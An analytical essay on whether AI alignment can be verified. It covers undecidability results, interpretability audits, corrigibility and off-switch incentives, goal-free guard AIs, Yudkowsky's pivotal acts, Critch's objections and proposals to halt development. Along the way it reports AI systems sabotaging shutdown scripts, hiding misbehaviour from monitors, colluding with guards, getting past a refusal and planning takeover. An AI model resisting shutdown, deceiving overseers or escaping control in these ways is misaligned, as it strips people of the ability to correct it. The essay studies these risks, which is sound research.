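In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to rule out some of the remaining possibilities. He asks whether developers who have shown that a self-rewriting AI is safe now can tell whether its next version will be safe.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that under certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can determine for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. He then concludes that no procedure can determine whether a program *already known to be safe* will stay safe. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. There, a program counts as "safe" if it finishes on every input, and the self-modification turns every program into one that finishes on at most one input. We therefore know that any safe program will become unsafe. Whether a program's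 status changes is undecidable in this example only because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the first version was safe. Under other rules, the question is undecidable even for programs known to be safe, so Gumbau Mezquita may be right about an AI that rewrites itself freely. But he hasn't shown this for every rule his theorem covers.

His result about chains of overseers relies on the same theorem. If each AI supervises the one below it, every assurance depends on the AI at the top, and he argues that nobody can certify that this one will keep working properly. Adding another supervisor above it creates the same problem for the new supervisor.

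The argument assumes that every supervisor can carry out any computation and rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita defends the first assumption by arguing that a weaker supervisor would see only part of what it is checking, but he gives no such defence of the second. A developer could freeze the supervisor, so that people would have a single fixed program to check. He accepts that such a check is possible in principle for a fixed, finite system. Checking may still be far too slow in practice, and a frozen supervisor may fall behind a system that keeps improving. Even without a theorem, nested oversight raises a practical worry, because people would depend on a top overseer that they couldn't assess.

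Another of Gumbau Mezquita's proofs is simpler and more worrying. If a checker judges a system only by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs, someone can always construct a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all the others. He doesn't claim that such a system would arise by accident, but an AI that recognised when it was being tested would come close. The proof doesn't apply to a checker that reads the program. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone who reads it can see is harmless on every input.

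*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a broader claim, and its mathematical case consists of other people's results. One of these comes from *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026), which examines how hard it is to certify that a system is aligned on every possible input. For simple neural networks, this is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For systems that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

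Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results but argues that the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee. That is true of a guarantee covering every AI, but a developer needs a guarantee only for the AI it intends to run. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) similarly infer from the theorems of Turing and Gödel that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

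Großmann's other two claims don't depend on computability. He argues that there is no fixed set of human values to prove anything about, and that individually aligned systems may still do harm together. In one experiment he cites, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents, but scored worse on ethics. If he is right, a valid proof that one system meets its specification would still leave much of the danger in place.

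### What developers could still guarantee

CSER compares the theorem to a better-known limit in mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that an entire operating system meets its specification, by writing the system so that people could check it.

Melo and colleagues propose the same for AI. Developers would start from parts and operations they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. They would also ensure that the system always stops. A language model normally produces each word with a fixed amount of computation, but an agent that runs the model in a loop might go on forever, so developers would have to limit the number of steps.

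If a system always stops and accepts only inputs of limited length, its alignment is decidable, since someone could in theory try every input. In practice there are too many to try. An input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable doesn't make it easy to check or make the system aligned. Today's developers also train models and then try to find out what they have made, rather than assembling them from proven parts. So the mathematics doesn't rule out a provably safe superintelligence, but nobody knows how to build one.

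Developers could also use a checker that approves a program only when it has a proof of safety and rejects everything else. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to checkers that always answer and are always right. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version in which an AI has to attach a proof to each action before taking it. Such a checker would never approve anything harmful, provided that the proofs proved the right property, but it would have to reject some harmless actions.

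This might be a small drawback when an AI writes software with a clear specification, but in medicine or politics, nobody can write down precisely what the AI should prove. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target, which looks harmless. Unknown to everyone, a pathogen in the wild relies on a closely related interaction, so the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. People relying on a proof based on what was known at the time would have approved the work.

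Finally, developers could settle for a low probability of failure, as Alfonseca and colleagues now do. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that the impossibility results generally hold even if people tolerate a small margin of error. But a limit on general checking procedures doesn't show how likely a particular system is to fail.

Großmann's more practical objection is that rare failures add up. If an AI fails once in a million tasks and performs a million tasks, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the reasoning of Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, in podcast interviews. Yampolskiy likens permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine and says that an existential failure allows no second chance. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures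 along the way. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to two questions that no theorem about computers settles: how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

A low failure rate is also hard to demonstrate. If a system passes all *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million passing results, with no failures, under the conditions of real use. Because of the King Lear problem, they couldn't safely create those conditions even once for an AI that might seize power.

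### Looking inside

Interpretability might let people predict a system's behaviour in situations they can't test, by showing them how the system works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers could tell that this account was wrong because they had traced the calculation. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

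Marks and colleagues tried something closer to a safety check in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, though the training data may have helped as much as the internals did, and the teams knew there was something to look for.

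By 2026 developers were using such tools in real decisions. Anthropic, for example, looked inside Opus 4.5 for signs that it recognised it was being tested. Großmann cites another method from that year, which looks for misbehaviour in a model's attention maps (records of which parts of a text the model draws on) and is meant to work on models it hasn't been applied to before. Some researchers have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to seeking partial understanding that helps with specific problems.

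These tools can reveal faults but can't yet rule them out. Anyone who relies on a clean result has to trust that the tool detects every kind of thinking that matters, that researchers have correctly labelled what it finds, and that the model hasn't learned to hide from the tool. Großmann cites evidence that training models against monitors of their written reasoning can teach them to conceal misbehaviour, and training against an interpretability tool might do the same. Melo and colleagues would prefer to design models to be understandable from the start, but nobody has shown that such models can match the abilities of today's models.

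### Building a system that accepts correction

If people can't be sure that a system is safe, they will want to be able to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the simplest case, an AI with a job to do and a button that shuts it down. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the press. It should also make sure that any AI it builds behaves the same way. Apart from this, it should do its job as normal.

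This is surprisingly hard to arrange for an AI that picks whichever action has the highest expected value. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that finishing the job is worth 100 to the AI and people have a 30% chance of pressing the button. Disabling the button subtracts 5 from the value of the outcome, and so does alarming people enough to make them press it. The AI's choice then depends on how much it values being shut down.

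| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Get people to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 95 | −5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 120 | 106 | 95 | 115 |

The AI disables the button if shutdown is worth nothing to it, and tries to get itself shut down if shutdown is worth 120. With these numbers, it leaves the button alone only if it values shutdown at between about 83 and 107. A more capable AI could presumably interfere with the button while losing less by doing so. If interfering reduces its payoff by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between about 99.7 and 100.1, which leaves developers almost no room for error.

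The right value also changes whenever the AI's prospects change. Soares and colleagues examined a formula that keeps it up to date by paying the AI compensation when someone presses the button:

compensation = expected value if not pressed − expected value if pressed

The AI then expects to do equally well whether or not people press the button, so it won't spend anything to make them press it or to stop them. But it also has no reason to protect the button. It will use a cheaper part even if that part breaks the button's wiring, and it will build helpers without shutdown buttons if those are cheaper. Because it receives full compensation for a shutdown, it also plans as if one would never happen. An AI running a steelworks, for example, wouldn't spend anything to make sure the furnaces could stop safely. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

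Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They made the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about their wishes. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to people and a 40% chance that the plan is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it instead leaves the decision to a human who knows the plan's worth, the human will block the plan if it is bad. The average then rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the AI defers.

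If the human judges correctly with probability *q*, deferring is worth 10*q* − 4. Below *q* = 0.6, the AI does better by ignoring the human. It also gains nothing by deferring once it is certain what people want, even if it is wrong. So this AI would accept correction only while it expected its overseers to judge well enough, and a wide capability gap could end that expectation.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that an AI should have no preference between shutting down earlier and later, which is different from valuing them equally. If someone valued being a doctor and being a musician exactly equally, a £1 rise in the doctor's salary would settle the choice. It usually wouldn't for someone torn between the two. Similarly, a small gain shouldn't lead Thornley's AI to disable its shutdown button. He and his colleagues have trained small agents in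 simple grid worlds to behave roughly like this, but those agents are far less capable than a superintelligence.

Melo and colleagues suggest making it costly for the AI to keep running. Its score would be

*R* − *α*e^(*βt*)

where *R* is its reward, *t* is the time it has been running, and *α* and *β* set how fast the cost grows. If *R* can never exceed 1,000, *α* and *β* are both 1, and *t* is in days, the cost overtakes any possible reward after about a week. This gives the AI a reason to stop eventually. It doesn't give it a reason to stop on the second day because its developers have changed their minds, or to switch off other programs that it has started.

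All of these proposals assume that developers can write down the AI's values as a formula. Developers can't do this for language models, so they have to hope that training produces the right attitude. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown.

With a corrigible system, people have to trust that its willingness to accept correction is real and would last once it could successfully resist. They also have to know when to correct it. Corrigibility stops the AI from resisting correction, but it doesn't help overseers recognise errors they would otherwise miss, which is the problem Wentworth began with.

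### A guard without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose separating intelligence from goals by building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. One use would be to guard an AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

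This amounts to the harm-checker from the proof, except that it gives a probability instead of a definite answer and can refuse doubtful cases. The theorem permits both changes. It also resembles a filter that Melo and colleagues describe, in which a "judge" program replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one.

The guard would consider several theories of how the world works instead of relying on the likeliest one:

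chance of harm = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × chance of harm if it is true)

Suppose that one theory has a 95% chance of being right and predicts a 0.1% chance that an action will cause harm, while a rival has a 5% chance of being right and predicts a 40% chance. A guard that relied only on the likelier theory would report 0.1%. Weighting each estimate by its theory's chance of being right gives about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the theory that is probably wrong. If developers had set the limit at 1%, a guard that used both theories would block the action.

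If a guard like this really has no goals, it has no reason to make a deal with the agent, which would remove the danger of collusion that Yudkowsky described. Developers would have to trust that training for accurate prediction doesn't accidentally give the guard goals. They would also have to resist turning the guard into an agent, which someone could easily do by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer. Melo and colleagues point out that a program that runs a well-behaved model in a loop can lose the guarantees that the model had on its own.

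The estimates also have to be right. If none of the guard's theories includes the real danger, the sum will leave it out, as it would have with Großmann's unknown pathogen. Großmann makes a similar point about a related proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, whose guarantees hold only if its model of the world and its definition of safety are correct. He also cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Those models are artificial, but an agent much more capable than its guard might find actions that the guard wrongly classifies as safe. The guard would probably have to be nearly as capable as the agent, and then people would need a way to confirm that the guard has no goals of its own.

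### If people could check the guard, would they need it?

The obvious way to confirm this would be to examine the guard's internals, but Wentworth claims that interpretability good enough to make an AI overseer safe would also make the overseer unnecessary.

He is right if the tools work equally well on the guard and the agent, but they may not. A guard could be smaller than the agent, or developers could design it to be easy to read. As a made-up example, suppose the tools reveal bad motives in 99% of treacherous guards but only 50% of treacherous agents. Assume the worst, that both systems are treacherous unless the tools show otherwise, and that developers replace any guard that fails the check. If a trustworthy guard stops 60% of a treacherous agent's attacks and an undetected treacherous guard stops none, the guard stops about 59% overall. The chance that a treacherous agent passes inspection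 and succeeds falls from 50% to about 20%.

If the tools also caught 99% of treacherous agents, the guard would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.4%. This is close to Wentworth's point that the tools account for most of the reduction in risk.

The time that inspection takes is another reason to keep the guard. Anthropic's researchers needed hours to trace what their model did with a single short prompt. People couldn't do this for every action of an agent that performs a million tasks a day, but they might examine a guard thoroughly once and then let it watch the agent. They would still have to confirm that their findings about the guard held in new situations.

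Wentworth's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, because the guard is worth having when people can understand it much better than they understand the agent. But the 60% figure obscures how hard it is for a guard to foresee what a much more capable agent will do. Interpretability could show that the guard is honest without giving it that ability. If the guard stopped only 5% of attacks, the risk in the first example would still be about 48%.

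## How does the criticism bear on pivotal acts?

An honest and able guard would make a developer's own AI safer but would do nothing about the AI of a less careful developer. Yudkowsky thinks somebody therefore has to use an advanced AI to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. He calls this a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying every GPU, the kind of chip companies use to train AI. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), a transcript of online conversations with the AI governance researcher Richard Ngo, he imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt the world's GPUs and nothing else.

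He doesn't propose to do this. In *AGI Ruin*, his list for MIRI, he calls it "a mild overestimate" of how powerful the real act would have to be. He told Ngo that he had in mind another act that would be easier to make safe, but didn't say what it was. He expects every such act to fall outside the range of ideas people will consider in politics. Using this example as a stand-in lets him discuss the power required and tell anyone who is appalled that he isn't planning it.

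### What counts as pivotal

Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Such an act either secures a good outcome for humanity or makes one drastically more likely. Until about 2021, researchers also used "pivotal" for catastrophes, but now reserve it for good events.

People often stretch the term "pivotal act" to cover any important action, and the entry warns against this. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety and a researcher wants to write about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. A long enough chain of such arguments can make almost anything seem pivotal. The LessWrong user Raemon repeated the warning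 in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022).

The entry compares the future to dealing cards until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that ends in disaster. Changing the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but not pivotal.

A pivotal act doesn't have to destroy anything. In another of the entry's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week, each would have about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would be working much faster than their competitors. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. Most of the dispute is about acts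 of this kind.

### Why nothing weaker would do

Yudkowsky's reasoning in *AGI Ruin* runs roughly as follows:

1. Other developers will soon have dangerous AI. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
2. The leader can't remove this danger by building only something harmless. A sponge is very safe, but owning one doesn't stop anybody else.
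3. Someone therefore has to do something that stops the others.
4. No AI that is safe merely because it is weak can do this.
5. Nor can people make a stronger AI safe by checking its plan first, because no plan that they could fully check would be powerful enough.
6. So someone has to direct an AI that could kill everyone, and rely on having designed it not to. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design holds.

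The fourth premise rests partly on the argument that if stopping the other developers were easy, people could do it today without waiting for AI. They can't, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. But an AI might be too weak to threaten anyone and still make stopping them possible, perhaps by giving governments better evidence or cheaper ways to inspect data centres. Yudkowsky replies that people have looked for such an act and found none. As with the mayor of Tokyo, the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the searchers were to find one if it existed.

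The fifth premise is item 30 of the list. If people can't perform the pivotal act themselves, the AI must know something they don't, if only that certain steps lead to the result they want. They then can't work out everything else those steps will do. The list also gives the example of showing someone from the thirteenth century the correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

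This argument is too quick, because people who can't find a plan may still be able to check one. Checking is often easier than finding, as Leike argues, and a simple program can check a formal proof. Yudkowsky accepts formal proofs as an exception. He told Ngo that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, he would drop everything else to pursue that. The Arbital entry describes such an AI, which can output only proofs of statements that people chose in advance. A program verifies each proof and then discards it, so that the AI can't use it to send a hidden message. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would protect the world.

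Item 30 is much stronger for acts in the open world, where no simple program can work out every consequence. People sometimes test what they don't understand, for example by trying a new drug on a few volunteers. But they couldn't test a plan to destroy every GPU this way because, as Yudkowsky points out, people would notice the failed attempts.

His standard of success is lower than his worry might suggest. He would accept an AI that performs the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He believes nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the chance below 50%, and that slightly more effort would probably bring it below 5%.

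Whether this is a good bargain depends on what would happen otherwise. If *f* is the chance that the act itself ends in catastrophe, and *r* is the chance that someone else's AI causes one even after the act has worked, the overall risk is

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

With *f* at 50% and *r* at 5%, the overall risk is 52.5%. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely without the act, that would be a large improvement. For David Dalrymple, who put the chance of extinction at 5–8% in January 2026, the act would raise the risk at least sixfold. Even with *f* at 5%, the overall risk would be 9.75%, still higher than his estimate. So a person can accept every premise about what a pivotal act requires and still reject the act, if they are less sure that catastrophe would follow without it.

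### An overseer for the whole world

Wentworth's argument about brittle plans supports Yudkowsky's doubts about AI overseers. Both expect people to miss what goes wrong between systems they don't understand, and Yudkowsky adds that the systems may make a deal with each other.

But the same argument counts against a pivotal act, which may be the most brittle plan anyone has proposed. It requires one AI to restrain every other developer on Earth, which is very close to Mickens's joke about asking Godzilla to deal with Mega-Godzilla. If Wentworth is right, something unforeseen will go wrong, and if item 30 is right, nobody will see it in the plan beforehand. An act that changes the whole world at once also leaves little chance of a second attempt.

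Yudkowsky would probably agree with most of this. He assumes that developers would have to align the AI *before* using it for the act, and most of his list explains why he thinks they aren't on course to do so. He uses the act largely to test alignment proposals, by asking how each would align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many fail, either because the system couldn't do anything so powerful or because a system that could wouldn't be easy to align. This fits Wentworth's more careful claim that a plan that uses a powerful AI can work if something else solves the hard part of alignment.

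Someone who dismisses nested oversight or debate as brittle can't simply propose a pivotal act instead, because they would still need to explain how developers could trust the AI that performs it. Any method that works for that AI might also make the overseers trustworthy.

One possible advantage of a pivotal act is that people might have to trust the AI only once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an act has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, while a system of AI overseers has a 2% chance each year. Over thirty years the overseers have a 45% chance of failing at least once, so the single act is safer. The comparison holds only if people can switch the AI off afterwards and nobody has to repeat the act.

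### Asking the AI to do less

Another way to need less trust is to give the AI a narrow task and only the ability that task requires. Yudkowsky wants this too, and told Ngo that people should look for the least dangerous and most easily aligned act that would still be enough. He expects any solution that works in practice to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it doesn't need. The rest would be getting it to think about one dangerous subject without inventing something that kills everyone.

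His suggestions include limiting how much the AI can attend to at once, raising the limit slowly, and stopping as soon as the AI can do the job. A commenter on a related post compared this to a phone app that asks only for the permissions it needs, and suggested removing code from an AI's training data. Under the transcript, another commenter proposed hiding so much about physics and human biology that the AI couldn't plan a takeover, and using only solutions that people could verify.

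Yudkowsky doesn't think these precautions make the act safe. One reason is that developers can't build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because both tasks use the same skill. Limits on an ability can also fail to hold. He recalled a language model that trained on passages of about 380 words or word fragments and then handled about 4,000. In the 2026 Medicare breach, a more recent example of a skill going beyond its task, the agent used its ability to find information to get past a refusal.

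The act also sets a minimum ability for the AI, since one too weak to perform it is useless however safe it is. Suppose people can reliably check an AI up to 40 on some scale of ability, a careless developer would build one at 100, and the act needs 70. Limiting the AI to 70 cuts the range of ability that people must take on trust from 60 points to 30. That is worth doing, and it might be enough if the developers understand the system fairly well. But it would eliminate the need for trust only if the act needed 40 or less, which the fourth and fifth premises rule out.

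According to Arbital's entry, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI that does only that act much safer to build. Neither Yudkowsky's list nor his talks with Ngo contain an answer that anyone could examine.

### Could research take the act's place?

Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be making progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought AIs might become far better than people at understanding the world before they became very good at seeking power.

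Ngo's reasons came from how humans and AIs learn. Evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. An AI trained to answer questions would have had much less practice at pursuing goals in the world, so it might be brilliant at research but poor at taking over. He imagined one that could run experiments for a few hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing if left alone for a month.

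Yudkowsky replied that alignment research would be a more dangerous task than building microscopic machines. An AI that solved alignment for people would have to think about how to write AI code and might need to model human psychology in great detail, and these are the two subjects most useful for escaping control. Calling the work an intellectual problem wouldn't make it safer, since whatever the AI writes affects the people who read it.

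They agreed that proving theorems might be a safer kind of work. Yudkowsky explained why science is harder to keep safe:

- People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a program can check a proof.
- The AI has to form theories about the real world.
- It may have to design experiments, which means planning actions for the sake of their effects.

He conceded that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider, without having built or run the collider, would be less dangerous than one that did its own experiments. But he could not think of a pivotal act that required only that kind of analysis.

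In a later discussion, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts* (2022), Yudkowsky said that science needs some deep thinking, such as inventing new concepts, and that an AI capable of it would probably also notice itself and the humans around it. He couldn't rule out an AI that did science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute, but he would be surprised to see one. Ngo found the position more persuasive after they talked through what inventing nanomachines would involve. It also made him expect general AI to take longer, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow systems.

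Since then, AI agents have done useful alignment research, which is closer to what Ngo expected. In work by Chen and colleagues, for example, the agents' methods beat those of human researchers. But in the same summer, hundreds of agents cooperated for days in an attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that agents' ability to sustain action in the world may not lag as far behind their research ability as Ngo had hoped. Neither case shows what would happen with an AI able to solve alignment for superintelligence.

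Ngo's proposal also has a gap that doesn't depend on how AIs think. A method for aligning superintelligence would help only the developers who used it. If a careful company published one but a careless company ignored it as too slow or expensive, the careless company could still cause a disaster. Research could therefore replace the pivotal act only if other developers adopted the results, whether because the method was cheap and obviously useful or because governments required them to.

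### What the intention does to people

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objects to pivotal acts for a different reason, which would apply even if the AI were perfectly aligned. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he accepts that AI could cause human extinction and that a single unsafe project might be enough to cause it. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer with a safe AI should use it to shut down all the others by force. By force he means hacking rivals' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, flooding the media with campaigns against them, or threatening to do any of these. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI company to do this.

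Critch argues that a company planning a pivotal act would do harm long before it could carry out the plan. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other institutions wouldn't want to work with it, and as it grew, its own staff would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty. Once it had a powerful AI, staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rivals would hear of the plan from people who changed jobs, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race harder and take more risks to build powerful AI first.

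The sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), looks at this from a chief executive's position. An employee who is willing to invade other companies for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the executive's own company.

These are predictions about how people would behave, and Critch offers little evidence for them beyond his own experience, but they are plausible. Several companies adopting the same plan would create a further danger. Suppose ten companies would each act as soon as they believed their AI was safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of believing this wrongly. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 65%, and a careful company can do little to reduce the risk from the other nine.

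Critch still wants humanity to try to change course. He thinks people have overlooked that a company needn't do everything alone. It could show influential outsiders what its AI can do before that AI becomes extremely powerful, and they could help bring in regulation. He even supports developing devices that could disable computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to build them.

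Critch calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. For example, the world might build an "AI immune system" consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if various states and companies designed, built and installed the parts. Critch expects a pivotal process to be safer because the world would change a piece at a time and nobody would have reason to fear a sudden move by a single company. He doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

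Yudkowsky answered in the comments by asking what "way more secure" means, who would control the devices, how those in control would watch every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are frightening, and that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague".

Other commenters raised further practical problems. A false alarm might mean firing a device into another country. To find rogue AIs, the system would have to examine far more data than people could read, so computers would do most of the monitoring. Software that complicated would have weaknesses, and a capable AI might exploit them to silence the alarm. The immune system would then be another AI overseer, with the same problem that Wentworth pointed out. Spreading ownership among many states would reduce their fear of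 one another, but it wouldn't make the software easier to trust.

Yudkowsky's reply works against this example, which Critch offered as a simplified sketch, but it doesn't show that every shared process must be as frightening as a pivotal act. The demand for detail also applies to Yudkowsky, since nobody can judge whether his preferred act is less dangerous than burning GPUs until he says what it is.

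A commenter on Critch's first post suggested treating the choice as a trade-off between technical ability and political power. Someone with unlimited technical ability could change the world without any political support, and someone with unlimited political power could do it without advanced AI. Any realistic plan will need some of both, so a plan that relies less on powerful AI has to rely more on agreement between people.

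### How long would it last?

Even a successful pivotal act might not protect the world for long. If someone destroyed every GPU tomorrow, engineers and researchers would still know how to make more and train models on them, and alignment researchers would have lost their chips too.

Software also improves, so developers need less hardware to get the same result. Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement in efficiency over seven years. If a dangerous AI needs 100,000 chips today and this rate continues, it would need about 2,300 after seven years, 52 after fourteen and just over one after twenty-one. Anyone trying to keep chips out of the wrong hands would eventually have to watch almost everyone, rather than a few huge data centres. Yudkowsky expects entirely new algorithms to matter even more than steady gains. He wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run a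 human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, though he thought getting close to that might take a hundred or a thousand years.

In a 2024 post listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, Thomas Cederborg argues that ending every rival project might gain little time because of what he calls "internal time pressure". The people running the remaining project might still have to decide quickly what goals to give a more powerful successor AI, and a hurried choice could be disastrous even if the AI did exactly what they chose.

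The simulated researchers would do better, because they would gain thousands of years of thinking time even if the act held off rivals for only a few months. Most other acts would require someone to keep enforcing the result. The AI would then need to stay in charge of something for years, so the advantage of trusting it only once would disappear.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI once chose its research partly by considering pivotal acts. According to Arbital's entry, if someone had thought of a way for the theorem-proving AI to change humanity's prospects, MIRI would have made research on it a high priority.

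MIRI has since given up hope of solving alignment in time at the present pace. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of alignment research, and later that year it said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

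This is a partial reversal. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that if powerful developers agreed to hold back, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely "across the whole Earth". MIRI now campaigns for that worldwide stop. In terms of the commenter's trade-off, its plan now needs extraordinary political agreement instead of extraordinary technical ability, and nobody would have to direct an AI they couldn't check.

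Yudkowsky's talks with Ngo had already touched on whether states could manage such a thing. Ngo pointed out that a pessimist in the 1930s might have expected people to be building nuclear bombs in their back yards within thirty years of the first one. Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear control had gone surprisingly well, but he thought physical facts had helped, such as the scarcity of uranium and the difficulty of building centrifuges. He also contrasted AI with bombs, which did not produce more and more gold as they were turned up until, at some unmarked setting, they ignited the atmosphere. He could believe that the great powers would keep control of AI for seven years, but only if they held all the training chips, making the AI more powerful brought no extra wealth, and everyone knew exactly where the danger began.

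## If control cannot be relied on, should developers stop, slow down or hand over?

MIRI wants a worldwide halt because it doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, or repair the damage if control failed. Others accept much of that argument but would rather slow development, hand decisions to AIs that seem trustworthy, or build stronger controls. Each option depends on something that could fail, though not always the AI.

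### Stopping

Advocates of a halt think it is justified even without certainty that superintelligence would be a disaster, because companies can't specify or check what goals their AIs end up with, and failure could be permanent. A halt would also limit other harms, such as sudden mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who doubt that AI will turn on its makers might support it too. People could keep using existing AI during a halt, and researchers could look for safer methods.

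Delay could also mean that more people die of diseases AI could have helped cure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Advocates of a halt can answer that extinction is irreversible while a halt would only postpone cures, and that narrower systems might do much of the medical work. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a disaster is, and the two sides disagree about that.

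Another objection is that a ban has to hold in every country for as long as superintelligence remains dangerous. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each year has a 20% chance of somebody starting a secret project, and that inspectors shut down 90% of these projects in time. The ban then has a 2% chance of failing each year, and about a 33% chance of failing within 20 years. If inspectors stopped 99% of projects, the chance of failure over 20 years would be about 4%. Their job would also get harder over time, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs.

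A ban could easily fail, but it isn't brittle in Wentworth's sense, because most violations would be recoverable. Inspectors know what a hidden data centre or a diverted shipment of chips looks like, and if they find either before the training finishes, they can still stop the run.

Governments would first have to agree to a ban. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning counts against a halt by the United States alone. It has less force against a treaty that binds both countries and lets each inspect the other, but neither government seems eager for one. President Trump rejected even Amodei's milder proposal to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the same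 proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Alberto recounts both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

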